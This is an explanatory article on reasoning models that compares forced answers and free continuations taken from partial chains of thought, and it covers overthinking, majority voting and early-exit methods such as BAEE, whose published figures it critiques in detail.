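# Answers taken from partial chains of thought: early answering, voting and overthinking in reasoning models

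## What is a reasoning trace, and how can an answer be taken from the middle of it?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) were early examples, and most leading models now work this way. Researchers call the working a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and call writing it "thinking". The trace is ordinary text in which the model restates the problem, tries an approach, checks a result, drops the approach and tries another. Most tests grade only the answer the model gives after the full trace.

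Because the trace is text, a researcher can cut it at any point and have the model answer from there. The result is an intermediate answer. Intermediate answers from successive cuts show what the model would have answered with less thinking, and whether the rest of the trace improved the answer.

### Tokens, attempts and votes

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and all the text so far, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input gives the same output, barring small numerical differences. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs on the same question diverge and may end in different answers. Two settings control how much the runs vary. A lower temperature shifts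 probability towards the most likely tokens, and a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding. A top-p of 0.95 discards the least likely tokens, which together make up the last 5 percent of probability.

In DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, a closing marker separates the trace from the answer, according to *Reasoning Parser*, a documentation page for LightLLM, a program for running such models. The model normally ends its thinking by writing this marker itself. Traces range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's developer documentation. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 8,281 tokens across six models on mathematics, science and coding questions.

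The simplest score for a model is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled attempt is correct, averaged over the questions in a test. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each independent attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, then pass@k for that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.4, pass@1 is 40 percent and pass@8 is over 98 percent. Pass@8 is an upper limit on the accuracy of choosing one of eight attempts, and a user can't achieve it because someone who already knows the answer has to pick the correct attempt.

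The majority vote needs no such person. The model makes N separate attempts, which end in the answers a₁ to a_N, and the vote returns the most frequent one:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

The term 1[aᵢ = a] is 1 when attempt i gave the answer a, and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a. The answer with the most votes wins, even if it has less than half of them. Researchers also call this method self-consistency. At p = 0.4, a large enough vote succeeds if the wrong answers are scattered across many values, but fails if the other 60 percent of attempts all give the same wrong number. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, note that such failures typically occur on hard questions, where pass@1 is below one half.

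Votes can also tie. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, ask that every voting rule specify in advance how to settle a tie and what to return when no attempt contains a readable answer. These choices can decide the result, as the example further down shows.

### Forced answers and free continuations

Both ways of taking an intermediate answer begin with a finished trace. The researcher cuts the trace at some point, keeps the text before the cut, called the prefix, and discards the rest. Studies place the cuts differently. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, cut at every tenth of the trace's length. Iwase and colleagues mostly cut once, after three quarters of the tokens. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, cut before words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" that signal a change of direction, and they call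 the segments between cuts subthoughts. Guan and colleagues cut at blank lines, after merging short paragraphs into steps of roughly 256 tokens. Cutting at a fraction of the length requires knowing the full length, so it works only on finished traces. A system that stops a running trace needs some other cue.

To get a forced answer, the experimenter ends the thinking, usually by inserting the closing marker, and adds a phrase such as "the final answer is", so that the model only has to fill in the answer. Wang and Zhu appended "Therefore, the final answer is" and the opening of the box in which models usually put mathematical answers. They decoded greedily and stopped when the box closed, or after 64 tokens. Guan and colleagues also ended the thinking at the cut, but then sampled 16 answers of up to 4,096 tokens each, using a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. A model can do a lot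 of arithmetic in 4,096 tokens, so their forced answers may contain working that Wang and Zhu's limit leaves no room for. The accuracies from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

In a free continuation, the experimenter gives the prefix back to the model without closing the thinking section. The model continues reasoning, ends the thinking itself and answers. Wang and Zhu sampled eight continuations from each cut, while Iwase and colleagues used one per cut in their main experiments. Hammoud and colleagues used one per subthought and tried both greedy decoding and sampling at a temperature of 1.

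Greedy decoding from an unchanged prefix of a greedy trace should reproduce the rest of that trace word for word. If the answers vary, the cause must be incidental, such as a change in the prompt format at the cut, rounding errors, or the fresh allowance of 8,192 tokens that each continuation receives in this setup. Sampling is a more straightforward way to explore alternative continuations.

Free continuations use far more tokens than forced answers. Take a trace of 2,878 tokens, the average that Wang and Zhu report for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 in thinking mode on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Nine forced answers, one at each tenth of the trace, take at most 9 × 64 = 576 tokens. If nine free continuations from the same points were each as long as the text they replaced, they would take nine tenths of a trace, then eight tenths, and so on down to one tenth, for a total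 of 4.5 traces, or 12,951 tokens. Wang and Zhu found that continuations are about 1.05 times as long as what they replace, which brings the total to about 13,600. The tokens for either method are in addition to those in the original trace.

With either method, the computer must also read the prefix, but it can store the result and reuse it. Iwase and colleagues count only generated tokens when measuring compute. Free continuations can run in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the bill.

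### An invented example

The following question, trace and answers are invented. How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5? Fifty are divisible by 2 and twenty by 5, but ten (the multiples of 10) are divisible by both, so the answer is 50 + 20 − 10 = 60. Suppose a model reaches 60 in its trace but then switches to a wrong answer. An experimenter cuts the trace after each of five steps and takes one forced answer and one free continuation from each cut.

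| The trace up to the cut | Forced answer | Free continuation |
|---|---|---|
| counts the 50 multiples of 2 | 50 | 60 |
| adds the 20 multiples of 5 and reaches 70 | 70 | 60 |
| removes the 10 numbers counted twice and reaches 60 | 60 | 60 |
| confirms 60 | 60 | 60 |
| wrongly takes back the correction and returns to 70 | 70 | 70 |

The last answer is 70, which is wrong. The forced answers follow the running total. At the first cut the model has counted only the even numbers, so it gives 50 when it must answer at once. A model that is allowed to continue completes the two remaining steps first. By the fifth cut the prefix contains the mistake, and both methods return 70.

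Under the voting formula, 60 wins among the free continuations by four votes to one. Among the forced answers, 60 and 70 tie at two votes each, with one vote for 50. Hammoud and colleagues break ties in favor of the answer that appeared first. That makes 70 the winner, because it came up at the second cut and 60 at the third. A coin toss would have picked 60 half the time. Both columns use the same trace, cuts and formula, but only one of the two results is correct.

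Both of these use the same formula as self-consistency, but self-consistency usually counts votes from separate attempts, each generated from scratch. Answers taken from one trace share text, so if the model misreads the question in its first line, every prefix contains the misreading. Four votes out of five from a single trace are therefore weaker evidence than four out of five from separate attempts.

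### Visible and hidden traces

To take an intermediate answer, an experimenter must be able to see the trace and give an altered version back to the model. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow both, because whoever runs the model controls every token of its input. The experiments described so far all used open-weight models, including Qwen3, small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

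The best-known closed products offer much less, according to their makers' documentation in autumn 2026. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought from its Claude models. Developers receive either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. Claude models from version 4.6 on also reject any request in which the developer has written the beginning of the reply, so the usual trick of adding "the final answer is" doesn't work. The newest ones accept only the default temperature. OpenAI also hides its models' raw reasoning tokens and offers an optional summary. Google returns only summaries for its Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models. All three companies charge for the full trace even though they hide it.

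A developer can still limit the number of tokens, but this is a poor substitute for forcing an answer. OpenAI warns that if the model reaches the limit while thinking, the response may contain no visible answer, and the developer pays for it anyway.

DeepSeek's own online service falls somewhere in between. According to DeepSeek's guide *Thinking Mode*, the service returns the chain of thought in a separate field, but the temperature setting has no effect in this mode. The Chinese edition, *thinking mode*, adds that in requests without tools, the service ignores any chain of thought that a user sends back from an earlier turn. So users can't necessarily cut and resume a trace just because they can see it.

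This affects how widely the findings apply. Wang and Zhu describe their free continuations as a black-box method because it needs only sampled text, not access to the model's internals, but it still needs a service that accepts a partial trace. Users of Claude, GPT or Gemini can do little more than take a majority vote over separate attempts, which requires only the final answers. For now, few people besides their makers can check whether the hidden traces of these models behave like the visible ones.

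### What researchers hope to gain

Researchers take answers from partial traces for three reasons, the most obvious of which is cost. Users pay for every token of a trace. Measurements of overthinking suggest that the correct answer is often available early, and in those cases a system that stopped there would save most of the expense.

They also hope for better answers. A trace can reach the right result and still end with a wrong one, as the invented example does. Hammoud and colleagues built their method on the idea that a vote over answers from earlier stages of the trace might recover the right result. Stopping the trace at the right point might do the same with less computation.

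Even without knowing the correct answer, a user can notice whether the answer keeps changing from cut to cut. If it does, the last one probably deserves less trust. Hammoud and colleagues measure the spread with Shannon entropy, which is zero when all answers agree and grows as they vary more. In the counting example, it is 0.72 bits for the free continuations and 1.52 bits for the forced answers. Iwase and colleagues instead cut a trace, have the model finish it again, and check whether it gives the same answer, on the grounds that right answers recur more often than wrong ones. A model that makes the same mistake from every cut would pass either check, so agreement makes an answer more likely to be right but doesn't guarantee it.

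## How soon does the correct answer appear?

When a model solves a question, the correct answer often appears by about the middle of the trace. It can appear much sooner on easy questions and tends to appear late on hard ones. The exact figure depends on which of several definitions of "appear" the researchers use.

### What counts as appearing

Some researchers look for the first place in the text where the model writes a correct answer. Others cut off the chain of thought at successive points, force an answer at each, and look for the first one that is correct, or the first one that matches the model's final answer, right or wrong. A stricter measure is the point at which the forced answer changes for the last time.

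In the counting example, the correct answer is 60, the last answer is 70, and the forced answers after the five steps are 50, 70, 60, 60 and 70. The definitions put the answer at very different points:

| Definition | Step |
|---|---|
| First correct answer written in the text | 3 |
| First correct forced answer | 3 |
| First forced answer equal to the last answer | 2 |
| Last change of the forced answer | 5 |
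| Forced answer correct here and at every later cut | never |

Judged by the first match with the last answer, the model was finished after two steps and the other three were unnecessary, even though the correct answer appeared only in step 3. This measure is convenient because it needs no answer key, but it shows when the model first reaches its own final answer, which is correct only if the trace ends correctly.

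*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studies four-digit and six-digit arithmetic problems. It distinguishes whether the model can give the correct answer at a given cut in its chain of thought from whether the answer stays correct at every later cut. It limits each intermediate answer to 16 tokens and discards any reply in which the model resumes the calculation, because such replies would make the answer seem to appear earlier than it did.

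Finding the correct answer by reading the text is also difficult, because the right number can appear in a trace by accident. A model might write 60 as a subtotal long before it proposes 60 as the answer. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) therefore grades mentions of the correct answer, from an explicit conclusion down to a passing occurrence. It studies pruned models, which have had some of their parameters removed to save computation and often fail to stop thinking. In many traces, these models stated the correct answer explicitly but never gave a final answer.

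A model may also be able to give an answer before writing it down. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses two methods to find when this happens on multiple-choice questions. One forces the model to answer partway through its trace. The other has a second language model read the partial trace and name the option the first model has settled on, or report that it is too early to tell. The two methods can place the answer at different points in the same trace.

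Studies also differ in how they treat unsolved questions. *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (2026) records where the first correct forced answer appears, or the end of the trace if no forced answer is correct. Leaving out the traces with no correct answer would make the average earlier. Some of the study's prompts include the answer key, so an early correct answer may come from the prompt rather than from reasoning.

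### The first measurements

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu et al., 2024) reports early measurements on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. Asked for the sum of 2 and 3, QwQ wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens, and the first correct one was complete after 39 tokens. Some of the later solutions converted the numbers to binary or Roman numerals to check the result.

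For a systematic count, Chen and colleagues used three sets of mathematics problems: ASDIV (elementary school), GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (high-school competitions). They defined a solution as a part of the response that contains an explicit answer. Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, split each response into solutions. Most responses contained two to four solutions.

In more than 92 percent of the responses that contained a correct answer anywhere, the first solution was already correct. It generally took up less than 60 percent of the tokens. For QwQ on ASDIV, it averaged 287 tokens, or 38.7 percent of the response. Chen and colleagues called the excess "overthinking", and the term is still used. Overthinking only makes the response longer if the answer stays correct, but it does harm if the model ends up with a wrong one.

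The 92 percent figure excludes questions that the model never answered correctly. A solution ends only when the model states an answer, so the first solution includes reading the problem, setting it up and any false starts that led to no answer. Even when the first solution is correct, its answer can therefore appear more than halfway through the response.

Later solutions also added few new ideas. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o group the solutions by method and found that the second solution often repeated the first one's method as a check, while the third was more likely to try something else.

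### Counts from 2026

In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) counted tokens on harder questions. They ran five open-weight models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on five test sets: MATH-500, the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME (a US high-school competition with 30 questions a year), OlympiadBench (olympiad-level problems) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options). They split each trace at blank lines, merged short paragraphs into steps of roughly 200 to 1,000 characters, and forced an answer after each step. They then looked for the earliest answer that matched the last one.

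Depending on the model, 41 to 52 percent of the tokens came after the model had reached its final answer. On half of the questions, most of the models had reached their final answer by 40 to 60 percent of the way through the trace. The strongest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, was no more efficient than the others and wrote over half of its tokens after reaching its final answer.

These counts include text written after wrong answers as well as correct ones. The smallest model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, got only 49 percent of the GPQA-Diamond questions right, so in about half of its traces the search for a match found the first appearance of a wrong answer.

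Lucky matches also make the estimated first match earlier. On a question with four options, five random guesses would include the final answer 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). The real effect is smaller because forced answers from neighboring cuts vary much less than random guesses, but adding cuts can move the first match earlier and never later.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, avoid this problem by looking for the last change instead of the first match. They forced an answer before any reasoning and again after every sentence. If A₀ is the answer without reasoning and A₁ to Aₙ are the answers after each of n sentences, the last change follows sentence

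$$t^* = \max\{\,i : A_i \neq A_{i+1}\,\}$$

and the model has its final choice from sentence t* + 1 onwards. The answers did flicker: on multiple-choice and numerical questions, traces contained about three brief flips each, in which the answer changed and then returned within a few sentences. A search for the first match can mistake such a flip for a decision.

Even by this stricter test, the model often kept writing long after its answer had stopped changing. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the answer changed at some point in only 32 percent of queries, and an average of 760 tokens followed the last change. The average covers four kinds of task, some of which hardly need reasoning. For numerical questions, Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable token, so two longer answers that begin with the same token would count as the same. Their measure also doesn't cover correctness,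 so an answer that never changes may have been wrong from the start.

The clearest recent figures on when the correct answer first appears come from Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DyCon*. They split each trace into steps at blank lines and, without forcing any answers, had a language model pick out the earliest step that contained the correct answer. The median position of that step, as a fraction of the total number of steps, was 0.327 for QwQ-32B and 0.427 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output in between. The results varied widely from question to question.

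Min and colleagues placed the answer later in the trace than Tu and colleagues did, even though forcing answers might be expected to place it earlier, because a model can sometimes give an answer before it has written it out. Several differences could explain this. The two groups used mostly different models, and Tu and colleagues do not name the test set behind their medians. Tu and colleagues also count steps, not tokens. If a trace opens with long calculations and ends with many short checks, the first third of its steps may hold well over a third of its text, so the same point looks earlier when counted in steps. In both results, a large part of a typical trace comes after the answer, but we can't use the gap between them to judge which models overthink more.

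### Easy and hard questions

Chen and colleagues found more repeated solutions on easier problems. On the two easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions per response and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6. On the two hardest, the averages were 3.0 and 3.9, even though the responses were longer. A hard problem takes more text to solve once, which leaves a smaller share of the response for solving it again.

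Their measure of efficiency partly hides this pattern. For N questions it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(c_1\frac{f_1}{L_1} + c_2\frac{f_2}{L_2} + \dots + c_N\frac{f_N}{L_N}\right)$$

where Lᵢ is the length of response i in tokens, and fᵢ is the number of tokens up to its first correct answer. The term cᵢ is 1 if the response contains a correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. For the sum of 2 and 3, the ratio is 39/901, or 4.3 percent. An unsolved question contributes zero, so a model can score low either because it finds answers early and keeps going or because it doesn't find them at all.

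Dividing the score by the model's accuracy roughly separates the two. The first two columns of figures below are Chen and colleagues' results for QwQ, and the last is the score divided by the accuracy.

| Test set | Accuracy (%) | Efficiency (%) | Share of response up to the first correct answer, solved questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 96.9 | 41.9 | 43 |
| GSM8K | 94.8 | 50.7 | 53 |
| MATH-500 | 93.0 | 52.3 | 56 |
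| GPQA | 59.6 | 51.4 | 86 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 38.4 | 82 |

The last column is an upper estimate because accuracy leaves out responses that contain a correct answer but end with a wrong one. The AIME row also covers only 14 solved questions. Still, the model finds the answer much earlier on ASDIV than on AIME, where it needs most of its response to solve a question. The two datasets have similar efficiency scores because the model keeps going after finding the answer on ASDIV and fails more than half the questions on AIME.

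An experiment by Tu and colleagues supports this. They let Qwen3-4B-Thinking write one step of reasoning, then inserted a sentence stating that it had finished thinking, followed by the marker that ends the thinking section. On GSM8K, accuracy fell only from 95.9 to 93.8 percent, while the average length fell from 1,494 tokens to 431. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 76.7 to 50 percent, a loss of eight questions out of 30. The model still wrote 13,506 tokens per AIME question, far more than one step would take, so it evidently kept reasoning in the answer itself. The 50 percent therefore overstates how accurate it would be with only one step of reasoning.

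How soon the answer appears also depends on the task. After Datta and colleagues smoothed out brief flips, about half of the multiple-choice questions showed no change of answer. When the model had to choose one tool from a fixed list, the answer almost never changed. Tasks like these have few possible answers, and the model can often choose one before it writes any reasoning. Including them in an average therefore understates how useful reasoning is for competition problems.

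### Why the rest of the trace need not be waste

Any count of the text after the correct answer relies on hindsight, because the researcher uses an answer key that the model doesn't have. In the counting example, the model gets 70 after the second step and 60 after the third, and nothing marks 60 as correct. The model checks both numbers, and it can't predict that the first check will correct an error and the second will confirm the result.

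In Chen and colleagues' data, the first solution was right in just over 92 percent of the responses that contained a correct answer, so in nearly 8 percent a later solution corrected a wrong first one. Stopping every response at its first solution would have saved a great deal of text but lost those correct answers.

An answer that has stopped changing isn't necessarily right either. Min and colleagues found the first point in each finished trace where three consecutive forced answers agreed. On average across models and test sets, the agreed answer was wrong 64 percent of the time, with rates of 37 percent on MATH-500 and 77 percent on AIME 2024. In 55 percent of the wrong cases, the model reached the correct answer by the end of the trace. This is a weak test of stability, because three steps can be as little as a few short paragraphs.

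The wording of the trace can also mislead. Tu and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognize, from a reasoning model's internal states, when the correct answer had appeared. The network often picked the step right after a phrase such as "Final answer" or "In conclusion". Sometimes the answer announced at that step was wrong, and the reasoning model would have corrected it later.

Training experiments also indicate how much the text after the first correct solution helps. Chen and colleagues trained QwQ to prefer shortened versions of its own responses. When those versions ended at the first correct solution, the average length on MATH-500 fell from 2,408 tokens to 1,016, and accuracy fell from 93 to 91 percent. When the versions also included the next correct solution, which serves as a check, the model averaged 1,331 tokens and scored 92.8 percent. The difference in accuracy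 between the two trained models is nine questions out of 500, so chance may account for some of it. But the result fits the idea that one check is useful and most of the others are unnecessary.

Studies of self-checking in general disagree about how much it helps. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which reflection mostly confirmed the existing answer and rarely changed it, and a study that credits reflection with preventing the reasoning from collapsing. It also reports that training on traces that include reflection makes a model's first attempt more accurate. If so, some of the benefit of checking appears in the first solution, and measuring how much text follows the correct answer would miss it.

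## Why does a forced answer differ from what the model would say if it went on?

Early in a trace, a forced answer often differs from the one the model would reach if it went on, because the model has to answer before it has finished the work. A study that forces answers may therefore first get the correct one from a later point in the trace than a study that lets the model go on.

Wang and Zhu measured this difference and named it the detection–extraction gap. They tested Qwen3 with 8 and with 32 billion parameters, each with thinking mode on and off, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at its medium setting. With thinking mode off, Qwen3 still writes out about 700 tokens of working on MATH-500. All the models answered questions from MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, and the Qwen models also took HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming tasks. At every 10% of each trace, they compared one forced answer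 with eight continuations.

These are the results on MATH-500 at the 10 percent cut, next to the accuracy of a full trace:

| Model | Full trace (%) | Free continuations (%) | Forced answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 76 | 70 | 25 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 90 | 74 | 21 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 82 | 75 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B, non-thinking | 91 | 76 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96 | 92 | 22 |

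On GPQA-Diamond the gap for gpt-oss-120b was almost as wide, at 82 percent against 19. The gap closes as the chain is cut later. In a finer test of Qwen3-32B in thinking mode on 50 questions, forced answers at the halfway point were right 91 percent of the time, slightly more often than continuations.

### What the wrong answers look like

Wang and Zhu show two questions that Qwen3-32B got wrong when forced to answer at the 10 percent cut, even though all eight continuations were correct. The first question asks for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. The terms form fifty pairs that each sum to −1, so the answer is −50. The forced answer was 50, and the sign was still wrong at the 80 percent cut. The second question defines f(x) = 2ˣ and asks for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). Applying f four times gives 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the square root of 65,536 is 256. The forced answer was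 4, the value after two applications.

For this model, Wang and Zhu counted 208 questions where continuations succeeded but forcing failed. They classed 59 percent of the forced answers as very short (one or two characters), 30 percent as intermediate results, and 11 percent as slips such as a wrong sign. The groups overlap, since the 4 in the second example is both short and an intermediate result. Their abstract gives the failure rate as 42 percent of the questions that continuations recover, but 208 is 42 percent of all 500 questions. Continuations met the threshold of six correct out of eight on about 350 questions, so forcing failed on nearly 60 percent of those.

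Wang and Zhu conclude that the model already has the answer but can't express it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) give a simpler explanation in *Thought Anchors*. They took 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, on ten hard problems that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time. After each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations and 100 forced answers, using almost the same phrase to force an answer as Wang and Zhu later did. Sentences that carry out a calculation changed the forced answers most, while sentences that make or reconsider a plan had more effect on the continuations.

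If a model reliably does a necessary calculation late in its trace, every earlier forced answer will be wrong, even though the final answer is predictable from the start. This is why the first forced answer in the counting example is 50 while the continuation gives 60. The number 60 doesn't have to be present in the model at the first cut for this to happen.

### The forcing phrase and the room to work

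Wang and Zhu also tried five forcing phrases on 100 MATH-500 questions. At the 10 percent cut, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B in thinking mode ranged from 5 percent, with a phrase that asks for a bare number, to 41 percent, with one that leads into an answer box. For gpt-oss-120b, the range was 0 to 26 percent. Continuations scored 80 and 94 percent, respectively, on the same questions, so no phrase closed the gap. Changing the phrase moved Qwen3-32B's accuracy by up to 36 points, almost as much as the 39-point gap that remained with the best phrase. Forced-answer accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which phrase was used.

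All five phrases prompt the model to answer immediately. Other procedures let it write less than that, or much more. *Reasoning Theater* closes DeepSeek-R1's thinking section and then takes a single token, which is enough for a multiple-choice letter. To keep Qwen3 within a token budget, Alibaba inserts a sentence about the user's limited time, closes the thinking section and lets the model write out a full solution (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025).

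Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, measured how much this room improves accuracy. On 387 mostly grade-school questions, Qwen3-1.7B thought until four forced answers in a row agreed. Returning that answer gave an accuracy 13.7 points lower than letting the model think on from the same text. Closing the thinking section and letting the model write a normal answer lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points. Most of the loss therefore came from denying the model space to work, rather than from ending the thinking. The proportions may differ for Wang and Zhu's first cut, which comes earlier and involves a far larger model.

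Given enough room, though, a model forced to answer can keep reasoning instead. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) inserted the closing marker partway through the traces of four models. Some went on reasoning in the answer section, then wrote a second closing marker. With one of the two stopping rules tested, this happened in 34 percent of QwQ-32B's responses on average, but in under 3 percent of Qwen3-14B's. It happened more often when the rule removed more of the trace, and never after a marker that the model had written itself.

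The extra reasoning was often useful. When Koh and colleagues made one of the models attend more strongly to the inserted marker, most of the affected responses, as intended, stopped reasoning. Accuracy on those responses fell from 92 to 80 percent on MATH-500 and from 84 to 68 percent on GSM8K.

### A bound on the gap

Wang and Zhu also describe the gap mathematically, as the total-variation distance between two distributions of answers from the same prefix. P is the distribution from free continuations, and Q is the distribution of forced answers. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of answers. It is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

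Suppose continuations in the counting example return 60 three quarters of the time and 70 otherwise, and the forced answer is always 50. The distance is 1, because the set {60, 70} has probability 1 under P and 0 under Q. The accuracy gap is only 0.75, the difference in the probability of 60.

The gap can never exceed the distance. The proof takes one line. If a* is the correct answer, the set that contains only a* is one of the sets over which the distance takes its maximum, so

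$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\max_A |P(A)-Q(A)| \;\ge\; P(\{a^*\})-Q(\{a^*\})=\text{gap}$$

The bound is correct, but it holds for any two distributions, so it doesn't explain why these two differ. Wang and Zhu attribute the distance to the forcing phrase, which they think pushes the model away from the text it would normally write. But the forced answer is also limited to 64 tokens, while a continuation gets thousands, and the distance includes the effects of both the phrase and the token limit.

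They also predict from the inequality that phrases with a larger shift will produce larger gaps, and report a perfect rank correlation across the five phrases. The inequality doesn't imply that prediction, because a large shift allows a large gap but doesn't require one. And they didn't measure the shift, but ranked the phrases by how unusual they expected each to be for the model. Their other main prediction, that the gap shrinks at later cuts, was correct, but the gap would also shrink if the model had done more of the work by then.

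### Is the answer settled at the cut?

Wang and Zhu treat a question as "committed" from the first cut at which enough continuations succeed. By this measure, they report that 52 to 88 percent of the tokens come after the answer is recoverable. But the model can also see the question, so a continuation from a 10 percent prefix may solve it anew. The success rate is evidence that the prefix contains the answer only if it is higher than the rate with no prefix.

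A full trace is a continuation from an empty prefix, so its accuracy is a rough point of comparison. Continuations from the 10 percent cut did worse than full traces in all five rows of the table above, and in all five configurations on GPQA-Diamond. The comparison is rough because Wang and Zhu give several values for the same success rate (70, 75 and 82 percent for Qwen3-32B in thinking mode), and at least one of them counts only questions that pass the threshold. Still, the results show no sign that the early prefix helps. By Wang and Zhu's criterion, a question that the model solves from scratch in six of eight attempts would count as settled before the first token.

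An appendix to their paper compares continuations with fresh attempts more directly. On MATH-500 questions that Qwen3-32B could solve in thinking mode, a majority vote over eight attempts from scratch was right 87.6 percent of the time. Continuations from the 10 percent cut were right 89.0 percent of the time, and those from the halfway cut 94.0 percent. A vote usually scores higher than the single attempts behind it, so comparing it with the continuations' average may understate what the prefix adds. But choosing questions that the model solved favors prefixes from successful traces. Wang and Zhu accept that an early prefix adds little accuracy on MATH-500, and say that it makes the model reach the answer sooner. Their measurements don't support the second claim, because the continuations were about 5 percent longer than the text they replaced.

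Two further checks support the same conclusion. When the trace was cut at 2 percent, or about 60 tokens, which is barely enough to restate a problem, continuations already succeeded 90 percent of the time. Wang and Zhu also replaced 30 percent of the tokens in a 10 percent prefix with random ones, and success fell by only 2.8 points. They take this as evidence that the answer is deeply embedded in the prefix, but we would expect the same result if the model hardly needs the prefix. At the halfway cut, the same replacement lowered success by 9.3 points, so later prefixes do seem to contain useful work.

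Showing that the answer is present before the model writes it would require other evidence, such as probes of the model's internal activity.

### What stopping early with continuations costs

Wang and Zhu used their continuations to build a stopping method, Black-box Adaptive Early Exit (BAEE). It samples eight continuations at the first cut and returns their most frequent answer if enough succeed. If not, it tries the next cut, and it uses the full trace if no cut qualifies. They report that BAEE removes 70 to 78 percent of serial generation and raises accuracy by 1 to 5 points. For the Qwen models, those figures come from a version that samples at all nine cuts, or 72 continuations per question. The version that stops at the first qualifying cut uses less compute, removes 68 to 73 percent of serial generation and leaves accuracy unchanged.

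These percentages count only the part of the original trace that BAEE makes unnecessary, and leave out the continuations. In a check on 100 MATH-500 questions with Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, an average of 2,163 tokens remained after the 10 percent cut, which makes the full trace about 2,403 tokens long. Each continuation averaged 2,276. Stopping at that cut therefore takes

$$240 + 8 \times 2{,}276 = 18{,}448 \text{ tokens}$$

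or 7.7 traces, nearly as much as eight separate attempts. Wang and Zhu acknowledge that the total rises, but they estimate it at about four traces for this model, which is hard to reconcile with the lengths they measured.

They recommend BAEE for saving time, since the continuations can run in parallel. But a user would wait for 240 tokens of the trace and then for a continuation of 2,276 tokens, a total slightly longer than the full trace. A live system also couldn't find the 10 percent cut while the trace is still running.

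### Where the accuracy gain comes from

BAEE applies its threshold to the share of continuations that are correct, which requires the answer key. Wang and Zhu list the method as needing no key, and say that a deployed system would measure agreement between the continuations instead. Their results suggest that the simulation used the key. With a threshold of five out of eight, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode stopped early on 85.6 percent of questions and scored 86.4 percent. Yet in the 100-question check, continuations on the questions it got wrong agreed 87 percent of the time by the halfway cut. A rule based on agreement would have stopped on most of those questions too, and returned wrong answers.

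For Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, BAEE corrected 29 wrong answers on 500 questions, or 5.8 points. This equals the net gain, so the method didn't turn any right answers into wrong ones. A stopping rule that used the answer key would guarantee this, because five correct continuations out of eight always win the vote. Much of the gain may therefore come from oracle stopping.

A token limit could explain another part. In Wang and Zhu's tests, Qwen3-32B scored 82 percent on MATH-500 with thinking and 91 percent without it. Alibaba, which allowed up to 32,768 tokens per response, reports 97.2 percent with thinking and 88.6 percent without it. For the 8B model, Wang and Zhu's thinking score is 21 points below Alibaba's. They give no limit for their full traces, but the traces are short. Those from Qwen3-32B averaged 2,878 tokens, while Vitenko measured 5,602 on the same test for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

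If a length limit cut off some of the full traces, BAEE would benefit, because each continuation could run up to twice the trace's remaining length. At the five-of-eight threshold, the gains were largest for the two thinking configurations, where this would matter most. They gained 4.4 and 5.8 points, while the others gained less than one. On HumanEval, where Qwen3-32B again did worse with thinking (64.6 percent against 82.9), BAEE added 13.6 points in thinking mode and 7.3 without it.

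On GPQA-Diamond, Wang and Zhu report a score of 74 percent for Qwen3-8B without thinking, while Alibaba reports 39.3, so a limit can't be the only difference between the two set-ups. Wang and Zhu also checked the 29 corrected questions and found that in each full trace the model had reached the right answer and then replaced it with a wrong one. They therefore attribute the gain to harmful overthinking, but a trace that a limit interrupts in the middle of a recheck could look much the same.

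## Does further thinking turn right answers into wrong ones?

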